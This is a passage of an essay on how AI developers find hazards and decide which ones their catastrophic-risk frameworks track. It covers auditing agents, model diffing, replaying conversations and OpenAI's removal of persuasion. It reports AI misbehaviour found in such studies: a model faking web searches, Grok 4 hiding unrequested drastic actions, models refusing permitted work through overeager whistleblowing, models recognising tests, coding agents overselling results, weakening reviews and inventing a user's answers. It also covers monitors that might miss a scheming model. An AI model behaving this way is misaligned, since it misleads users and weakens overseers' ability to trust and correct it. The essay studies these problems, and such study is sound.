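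OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 series. Engineers might not think of calculator hacking even after a week of working with guidewords and control diagrams.

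This argument is easy to overstate, though, because anyone could have put "misleads users about what it has done" on a list, even if nobody seems to have predicted the calculator trick. But that entry would not have led testers to look at the browser. Observation is probably most useful for hazards like this, where the general type is familiar but the particular form is new.

### Red-teaming without a target

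When testers check for a known threat, they start with a threat model, so they know what to look for, such as working ransomware, and what result would worry them. In open-ended red-teaming, they explore the AI model without restricting themselves to predefined categories of risk. A developer learns much less when an open-ended test finds nothing than when a test for ransomware finds nothing, because the open-ended testers may have looked in the wrong places.

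*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes open-ended red-teaming a standard part of risk identification. It was written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Developers first go through the risks in the published literature, and can exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Red teams inside and outside the company then look for risks that the literature missed. These teams need relevant expertise, enough time and access, and a systematic way of exploring the model. The developer should promise not to suppress what the outside teams find.

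Their example of a surprise involves long context, a model's ability to read a large amount of text at once. A developer's biological threat model might assume that the AI model can help only with what it learned in training. If a red-teamer pastes in several hundred pages of laboratory manuals and the model gives good advice based on them, that assumption is wrong, even though the model's training hasn't changed.

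Campos and colleagues would have the developer examine this finding in stages, moving to a more thorough review each time the problem still looks serious. Other testers might first repeat the experiment with different manuals. Analysts could then draw a fishbone diagram of the possible causes. If the finding holds up, they would write a step-by-step scenario in which, for instance, a novice collects manuals, gives them to the model and uses its advice to fix a failed experiment.

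The scenario then needs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, such as the model's score on laboratory questions when it is given the manuals. A key control indicator measures the protection, such as how often a filter stops the model from using dangerous documents. The developer sets a threshold for each. If the model's score passes the first, the filter must meet the second. If the filter can't, Campos and colleagues say development should stop until it can. The unexpected finding now has its own threat model and tests, like any other hazard.

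Campos and colleagues want developers to do most risk modelling before the final training run, to avoid delays later. But open-ended red-teaming can't start until there is a model to test, so it finds unexpected hazards close to release, when the company has the most reason to treat them as minor.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers that sign it to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and properties in their model evaluations (Measure 3.2). The Code also calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. One version of METR's *Safety security framework* has separate headings for open-ended red-teaming and for integrating its findings. Integration is easy to neglect, since a red team can report unexpected findings that nobody adds to the risk register.

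### Auditing agents

Human red-teamers can read only so many conversations, so developers increasingly have AI models do the probing. With Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation for an auditor model to explore. In one, the auditor poses as a partner at a wealth management firm and leaves a file where the target, the model being tested, will find it. According to the file, the target will get new instructions the next day to push clients into risky investments.

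An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and simulates the tools. If the target model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation, so that researchers know which transcripts to read.

Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, using 111 seed instructions. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A planned test for whistleblowing would probably have checked whether models reported real crimes. The harmless cases suggest that models were partly reacting to narrative patterns, which is a different hazard from being too eager to report crime.

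Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, including some about AI agents that collude. When researchers read transcripts of xAI's Grok 4, they noticed that it often took drastic steps nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. Separate scores for initiative and deception would have shown that both were high, but not that they occurred together.

Petri is not fully open-ended, because people still choose the situations it tests. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch but were better at varying ones that people had written. Petri therefore explores many variations on hazards that someone has already at least partly imagined. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, and has handed its development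 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Programmers use a "diff" tool to see which lines of code changed in an update, so they rarely reread the whole program. Model diffing applies the same idea to AI. Researchers look for differences between two models, without having to say in advance what those differences will be, and then decide which ones matter.

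Researchers used Anthropic's diff tool to compare the internal workings of small models with publicly available weights. They broke each model's internal activity into thousands of features, which roughly correspond to concepts, and picked out those that only one model had. One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B controlled censorship on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They found this feature in all five attempts. But only a small fraction of the features may matter for safety, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on frontier models when they published.

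Comparing two models may not require looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model comparing two models' answers did about as well as a method based on internal features. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent also writes the questions. It puts them to both models, guesses how the models differ and tries to disprove that guess. It has up to ten rounds of questions, and the researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models.

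Many of the agent's findings were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. But the agent also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused, which a developer could add directly to a misuse register. It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave suicide helpline numbers to people who had asked about weapons and hadn't mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro no longer did this.

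The agents were better at identifying what had changed than when it had changed. Google DeepMind's agent also missed a behaviour that other researchers had planted by training a model to assume that its user was female. It reported instead that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the training, which had changed much else about the model. That may be fair, but a real update also changes many things at once, and the most noticeable change won't always be the most dangerous.

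Diffing also does not reveal faults that both models share. Anthropic suggests that diffing might have caught the flattery that appeared in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, since the previous version was less flattering. It would be much less useful for a hazard that had been present for years.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI combine a comparison between models with an analysis of real use. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and automated graders count the known kinds. After the new model is released, the researchers repeat the measurements on real conversations to check their forecasts. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra worked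 in much the same way.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

The method was also good at forecasting whether known problems would get better or worse. Across several releases, the frequency of some kind of forbidden content changed substantially in 13 cases, and the method predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven. But when the researchers forecast actual rates for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which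 it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers think the main cause was a mismatch between their simulation and the real product, which engineers could fix.

Privacy limits what this kind of analysis can cover. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and reported only totals and statistical comparisons. For the ChatGPT study, they left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's current coding agent. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove many of the settings where a coding agent could do damage. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were less accurate.

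### What developers learn after release

Some hazards appear only when people use a model for real work, so developers can monitor that use. OpenAI, for example, has another model review its internal coding agents' sessions and send suspicious ones to human staff (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The review takes place after a session ends, so it can reveal a hazard but can't prevent the first case. This is acceptable if the agent wrote a misleading summary, but much less so if it attacked somebody's server.

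OpenAI built the monitor with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that if OpenAI's latest model were scheming, it might not report itself. A developer could reduce this risk by using several models as monitors and having people read a random sample of the sessions that no monitor flagged.

Developers also learn from outsiders, through four main channels. Each gives a distorted picture of what is going wrong.

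| Source | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws | Flaws that a skilled person can demonstrate | Slow harms, and anything outside the categories that earn a reward |
| Threat-intelligence reports on how attackers use AI | Methods that real attackers have tried | Attackers whom nobody caught, and cases the company chose not to publish |
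| User complaints | Failures that annoy or surprise people | Mistakes that users don't notice, and flattery that they enjoy |
| Incident databases | Patterns across many companies | Events that nobody reported, and harms that never made the news |

Totals in incident databases are easily mistaken for measurements of how often a hazard occurs. If a database lists 20 cases of agents deleting files one year and 60 the next, agents may have become more error-prone, people may have used them three times as much, or journalists may have become more interested. Calculating a rate requires knowing how often agents handled files safely. A single well-described incident can still be valuable because it proves that something can happen and often shows how.

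A bug bounty has a different problem, which is that its reports reflect what the developer pays for. If the developer pays only for jailbreaks in biology, the reports will be mostly about biology, and someone who reads them a year later may conclude that the model is weakest there.

All four could have missed calculator hacking. A user who got the right sum had no reason to complain, no criminal was involved, and journalists would have had little reason to report it. To find it, a developer would have needed to examine the model's actions as well as its answers.

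### When a model recognises the test

Observing a model is less useful if it behaves differently when observed. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. This is a strong argument for replay, whose conversations look real because everything except the last reply comes from real use.

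Auditing agents have more trouble keeping models from recognising a test because they invent the whole scenario. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took less unprompted initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among duller material. A low score could therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it missed the opportunity. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests inside the same software that surrounds the model in real use.

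Most of Anthropic's realism work relied on models stating in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, saw such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The percentages alone don't show whether the newer model suspects tests less often or just mentions its suspicions less often.

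### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a model that behaves naturally may fail so rarely that testers never see it happen. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

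(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

After 300 clean trials, an agent could still be deleting the wrong files once in every 100 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would happen 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, but a popular product might produce one within days.

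The formula is also optimistic in practice. It assumes that graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which Petri's invented situations don't. The trials must be independent too, and 50 variations on one seed instruction aren't. Finally, a bound on random failures doesn't limit how often attackers can cause one, because they will repeat a rare failure on purpose once they find it.

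Researchers can look for rare failures more efficiently by making them more common. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes one way to do this. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score called a logit. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the scores before and after an update and exaggerates the change:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

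A larger α means more exaggeration. Suppose an update raises the odds that a reply begins in some harmful way a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. With α set to 1, amplification raises the odds another hundredfold, to about 1 in 100. Testers would then need around 300 samples, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing such a reply.

Amplification helps testers find the hazard, but the amplified rate isn't the rate customers would experience. Like other forms of diffing, it also can't help testers find a rare failure that the update didn't make more likely. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. The estimate would then still reflect the real rate, but testers would have to know which conversations are risky.

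### Watching the coding agent

For the coding agent, observation would help most with the deleted files. The developer could replay past sessions with the new agent and check which files it tries to delete. It shouldn't test the agent on live systems, because the test could delete real files. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model simulate the tools, giving it a copy of the original code and records of how real tools had responded. When a model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. After release, customers would also complain quickly and loudly about lost files.

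Malware is mostly a known threat, so open-ended testing would reveal new ways to get the agent to write it rather than a new hazard. A red-teamer might discover that the agent refuses to write ransomware but will write each part if the requests come from different projects. Threat-intelligence reports could show whether criminals had found the same trick. The agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal that its weights had been stolen, so security staff would still have to handle that risk.

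Replaying old sessions probably wouldn't reveal the attack on an outside system if the agent in those sessions had no web access. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method works when affordances change suddenly. An auditing agent could test for such attacks by simulating an internet, giving the coding agent a task it can't finish and watching what it does. Somebody would still have to think of the impossible task, as OpenAI did only after the Hugging Face attack, or give a red team enough time to find it.

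Analysis of real use is most useful for finding dependence on bad advice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used one model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and a second to challenge the first model's most serious findings. In a public collection that supplied some of the sessions, agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of cases, for instance by claiming success after reading an error message. They weakened the review of their work without permission about as often.

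In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and recorded them all as the user's own. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from. A user who had stopped reading the agent's summaries would have built the project on the invented decisions and would not have known to complain.

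A single session can't show that a user is getting into this habit, so the developer would still have to follow users over time. If users checked the agent's work less each month while the agent overstated how good that work was as often as before, the developer would have good reason to add dependence to the register, even if no one had complained.

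## Does the entry test for catastrophic risk discard hazards that matter?

Developers use an entry test to decide which hazards their catastrophic-risk teams assess. A developer may therefore add dependence on bad advice to its risk register, but its catastrophic-risk team may never assess it. Hazards that pass the test get thresholds, regular testing and a promise of stronger safeguards. Developers handle the rest through ordinary policies and monitoring, or not at all.

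### Three entry tests compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed test. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which draw partly on an earlier framework from Meta. Meta used four criteria in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, which wants safety frameworks to stay narrow, lists four features of the risks that belong in them.

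| Condition | OpenAI (2025) | Meta (2025) | Frontier Model Forum (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway | Plausible | Credible, even if unlikely |
| Size | Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Catastrophic | Severe and large-scale, such as tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| What AI adds | Net new: not achievable as described with tools from around 2021 | Net new | More risk than existing tools create |
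| Speed or permanence | Instantaneous or irremediable | Irreparable | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |
| Measurement | Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | None | None |

Small differences in wording could change which hazards pass the test. Suppose a cyberattack stopped a country's banks for a week and cost hundreds of billions of dollars before engineers restored everything. OpenAI would count this harm because people would feel it immediately, but Meta's criterion, read literally, would exclude it.

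In 2025, the biggest difference between the entry tests was that only OpenAI required a risk to be measurable. Meta has since moved closer to OpenAI. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which succeeded its earlier framework in 2026, Meta holds some potentially catastrophic outcomes back for research until it can measure them rigorously. After a meeting of experts on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) instead recommended numerical estimates where modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling where it isn't. Under that approach, a hazard would not be discarded just because nobody had built a test for it.

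A hazard can be missing from a framework one year and present the next. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the new version of its framework has a section on loss of control, which the 2025 version lacked. Meta tested its Muse Spark model for dangerous autonomy before releasing it, which the earlier framework gave it no reason to do, and concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to pose that risk.

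OpenAI's criteria may also change soon. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the framework in September, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. These measures help OpenAI manage the hazards it already knows about, but they don't determine which hazards it tracks.

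### The effect of requiring all five

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that a capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. This makes the test stricter than any one criterion suggests. Suppose a hazard really does deserve to be tracked, and reviewers have a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the hazard gets in is:

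0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Careful reviewers would therefore leave out about four in ten of the hazards that deserved a place. The true figure would probably be lower because mistakes tend to occur together. For example, if nobody can measure a hazard, it is also hard to show that it is severe. A strict test also keeps out many hazards that would waste the team's time.

OpenAI has a second list for some of the hazards that fail. Its Research Categories are for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. There are five of them:

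- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than in real use
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

For hazards on its second list, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sometimes promises specific action too. If a model might be sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI will try to overcome this or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A hazard that fails the entry test can therefore still get attention if OpenAI puts it on this list.

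### One hazard that passes and one that fails

The coding agent has hazards on both sides of the line. One is that a small criminal group could use the agent to find unknown flaws in well-protected software and shut down water and power systems. Another is that programmers could come to depend on the agent's bad advice. Under OpenAI's criteria, an analyst might assess them like this:

| Criterion | Attack on water and power systems | Dependence on bad advice |
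|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. The agent finds a flaw, and the group uses it to reach the equipment. | Probably. Programmers stop checking, faulty code spreads, and an important system fails. |
| Measurable | Yes. Testers can ask the agent to break into protected software. | Not easily. The harm depends on what users do over many months. |
| Severe | Yes. A long failure across a large region could kill thousands. | Unclear. Most faults would cost little, and nobody knows the total. |
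| Net new | Yes. In 2021 a small group could not have done this at the same cost. | Partly. People trusted automated systems before, but not for this much work. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. The harm starts when the pumps stop. | Not at first. Programmers can start checking again until they lose the skill. |

Dependence fails on measurement, and the analyst couldn't defend a clear "yes" on severity either. On the last row, OpenAI accepts slow harm if no feasible measure could remedy it, so slowness alone doesn't exclude dependence. But for many slow harms, the evidence that nobody can reverse them comes only after they have happened. In the early years, when a developer could still act, programmers would still have the skill to check code, so the hazard would fail this criterion.

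This also limits what developers gain from open-ended testing and monitoring. The Forum suggests judging newly discovered risks by the same four features, so a hazard that fails the entry test because it is slow would still fail if testing or monitoring found it.

### How high is the severity floor?

OpenAI has two frameworks, each with its own severity floor. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers risks including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures follow the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

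If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the newer threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. Other organisations use different thresholds.

| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm | Single incident or event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
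| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars | No |
| UK National Risk Register, as the Forum reports it | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes |

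For hazards that OpenAI already tracks, how high the threshold is may not matter much. An attack on hospitals that killed 80 people and cost $3 billion would fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold but meet the governance framework's. OpenAI would test for the capability behind it either way, because the same skill could cause something much worse. The threshold matters more for an untracked hazard whose worst plausible case is a few hundred deaths, because the Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to build a test for it.

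OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Governments and companies have chosen figures that differ by a factor of hundreds, and none of these documents contains a calculation showing that the extra attention is justified at one level but not at another.

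### Harms that build up slowly

The newer floor is lower, but its single-incident wording could exclude harms that the older one might include. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, in which a sudden event causes a catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until it can no longer cope. A single-incident test is less suited to accumulative risks than to decisive ones.

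Suppose two million programmers stop checking their coding agents' work, and the resulting faults cost employers an average of $1,000 a year per programmer. The total is $2 billion a year, twice the newer floor, but no single incident costs more than a few thousand dollars. Now suppose one of these unchecked faults gets into widely used software and causes a $1.5 billion outage. That counts as a single incident, but investigators would probably describe it as a software flaw and might recommend fixing it without noticing that programmers had stopped checking.

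It can also be hard to decide what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes the agent delete files at 5,000 companies on the same day, a regulator could reasonably call this one incident because it has one cause. If the same agent deletes the same number of files over two years because it misreads instructions, the deletions arguably also have one cause, but most people would see thousands of incidents.

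OpenAI's definition of systemic risk *includes* harm from single incidents, so other severe risks can qualify too. The framework covers influence operations, for example, which usually work through many small acts rather than one event. Slow harms can therefore qualify when a regulator names them, as the EU's Code of Practice does with harmful manipulation, but they are much less likely to qualify otherwise.

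*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a similar gap. It examines six catastrophic risks. Frontier companies typically base their tests on three of them: CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. Chin added the other three, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, partly because people increasingly regard them as credible.

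Chin also distinguishes linear pathways, in which one step leads to the next, from non-linear ones, which have feedback loops and cascading effects. Chin classes CBRN risk as linear because a malicious person uses a capable model and harm follows directly. This helps explain why CBRN risk passes entry tests so readily, since a plausible pathway from a model to a pathogen to deaths is easy to write down and its steps are easy to test. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests methods such as STPA.

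### What happened to persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case of a hazard that went in and out of a developer's frameworks. It was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI's concern was cost. Highly persuasive material usually takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce it for almost nothing. OpenAI defined four levels:

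- **Low:** The model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** It matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source.
- **High:** It is as persuasive as someone who changes a whole country.
- **Critical:** It can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, so a High score on persuasion at that stage would block release. OpenAI described its four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Persuasion qualified, even if it killed no one directly, because some catastrophes would depend on it, such as an attack in which a model talks an employee into revealing secrets.

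OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, explaining that the framework now focused on a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It also said many of these risks needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and laws for showing where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

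OpenAI kept parts of its old persuasion category, which had covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Deception now comes under "undermining safeguards", and long-range autonomy includes social engineering during an attack. OpenAI mainly dropped mass persuasion, along with the rule that a sufficiently persuasive model could not be released.

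OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject on May 28, 2026, when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which includes harmful manipulation as one of its four categories. OpenAI thus treated manipulation as a systemic risk for legal purposes but still left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework. Its approach to assessing manipulation remains exploratory.

### Was the removal sound?

OpenAI did not publish whether persuasion met each criterion, but its earlier work makes some of the answers fairly clear. It had already described plausible pathways in 2023. Persuasion also seems to qualify as net new, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same cost, and low cost was the reason OpenAI tracked persuasion.

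Researchers can compare a model's arguments with an opinion piece by seeing how many readers change their minds, but they can't run a trial to measure a model's effect on a whole country. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had already proposed a more practical threshold, a tripwire for models that dramatically increase the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. The test would measure how much people's views or actions change for a given amount of money spent.

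Persuasion probably failed the test on severity. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might not directly cause any of these. But the result depends on which scenario an analyst chooses. A campaign that persuaded millions of people to refuse a vaccine during a deadly pandemic could kill thousands, and that harm would be irreversible.

OpenAI's point that persuasion needs society-wide solutions is a weak reason for removing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Biological weapons also need a response from society, yet OpenAI still tracks biology. It also promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches its Critical biological threshold.

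OpenAI seems to have accepted an indirect route to catastrophic harm for AI self-improvement but not for persuasion. It made self-improvement a separate tracked category in the same revision that removed persuasion. Faster AI research doesn't injure anyone by itself. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could arrive too quickly for its oversight to keep up, with consequences that it describes as hard to predict. This is a sensible worry, but the route to thousands of deaths is at least as indirect as it is for persuasion.

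A wider definition of harm would make the list of hazards longer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports experts' estimates of how severe risks would be across ten areas, which include democratic norms and civil rights as well as physical harm and financial loss. According to Airia, a software company that summarised the study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over five years under current conditions. These are opinions about AI as a whole, so they can't show that a particular model is dangerously persuasive.

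Google DeepMind made the opposite decision. Its September 2025 framework, published five months after OpenAI's revision, included harmful manipulation as a misuse domain with its own capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the critical threats that needed the most rigorous governance, so it wasn't simply applying a lower standard to everything. In April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Both companies are concerned with severe harm, but they disagree about this hazard, and neither has published enough for an outsider to work out why. Without a published method behind it, Google DeepMind's decision doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong.

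OpenAI had a reasonable case for taking persuasion off the tracked list, since the higher levels were hard to test and the harm was hard to count. Its case for leaving mass persuasion out of the Research Categories is much weaker. Those categories are meant for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need better threat models and tests, and persuasion fits that description well. Mowshowitz reports that when he asked OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the argument, its output recommended putting persuasion back as at least a research category.

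### Maynard's four filters

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, starts from the persuasion case. Maynard compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain when companies write their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that are filtered out can become "orphan risks". He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

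Maynard developed the paper from an earlier one he produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which is one of the companies he examines. He rewrote it himself, and the documents he relies on are public, so anyone can check his comparisons.

Measurability and severity match two of OpenAI's stated criteria, and the cases support both. Few hazards are more severe than nuclear weapons, but OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories because so much of the subject is classified, which makes the risk hard to measure. Persuasion fared worse than nuclear weapons even though researchers can at least run experiments on it, so severity, as OpenAI defines it, explains that result better than measurability does.

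Auditability presumably means how easily someone can check that a company has kept its promises. It also fits the cases, since an outside laboratory can repeat a cybersecurity test but can't see whether OpenAI's staff are catching influence operations. This filter is hard to separate from measurability, though, because a numerical test makes a hazard easier both to measure and to audit.

The evidence that competitive cost deters companies from tracking risks is mixed. OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though it promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Cybersecurity risks have also been expensive to control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra's possible Critical status as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI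 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI has also held back Astra until it can meet its safety standards.

However, OpenAI chose these categories before it had to pay those costs, so we can't infer from them what it would choose today. A persuasion threshold might also have hurt the business, because customers use language models to write advertisements, speeches and sales emails, but nothing in the published documents shows that this influenced the decision. To test this filter properly, someone would need to see the internal discussions.

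Competitive pressure plays a more visible part after a hazard has entered the framework. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. This can change how OpenAI handles a tracked hazard, even if it doesn't remove the hazard from the list.

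An account based on the four filters also needs to explain why Google DeepMind put manipulation in a framework it wrote for itself. One possible explanation is that the EU rules behind the Code of Practice had taken effect the month before. Maynard notes that there was little sign that harm had suddenly become more likely before OpenAI brought manipulation back, and he attributes its return to regulators. Regulation may also explain Google DeepMind's decision, but the timing alone can't prove it.

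### Can outsiders check what happens to excluded hazards?

Developers reply that a hazard outside the catastrophic-risk framework still gets attention. OpenAI has its Model Spec, usage policies and misuse investigations. Meta says its wider governance covers more risks than the framework does. If these systems work well, an entry test only determines which team deals with a hazard.

Outsiders can check part of this by reading the Model Spec, testing whether a released model refuses to write political propaganda, and reading OpenAI's reports on influence operations it has disrupted. But they can't tell how many operations OpenAI missed, or what it would now do if a new model turned out to be far more persuasive than any human. In 2023, OpenAI's public policy was not to release such a model unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium.

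Maynard makes a similar criticism. He accepts that OpenAI's responses to persuasion are real but says they are discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses agreed in advance and no versioned public record of how its thinking and commitments change. The last point is a little too strong, since OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and announces major updates to it. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they do behave. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

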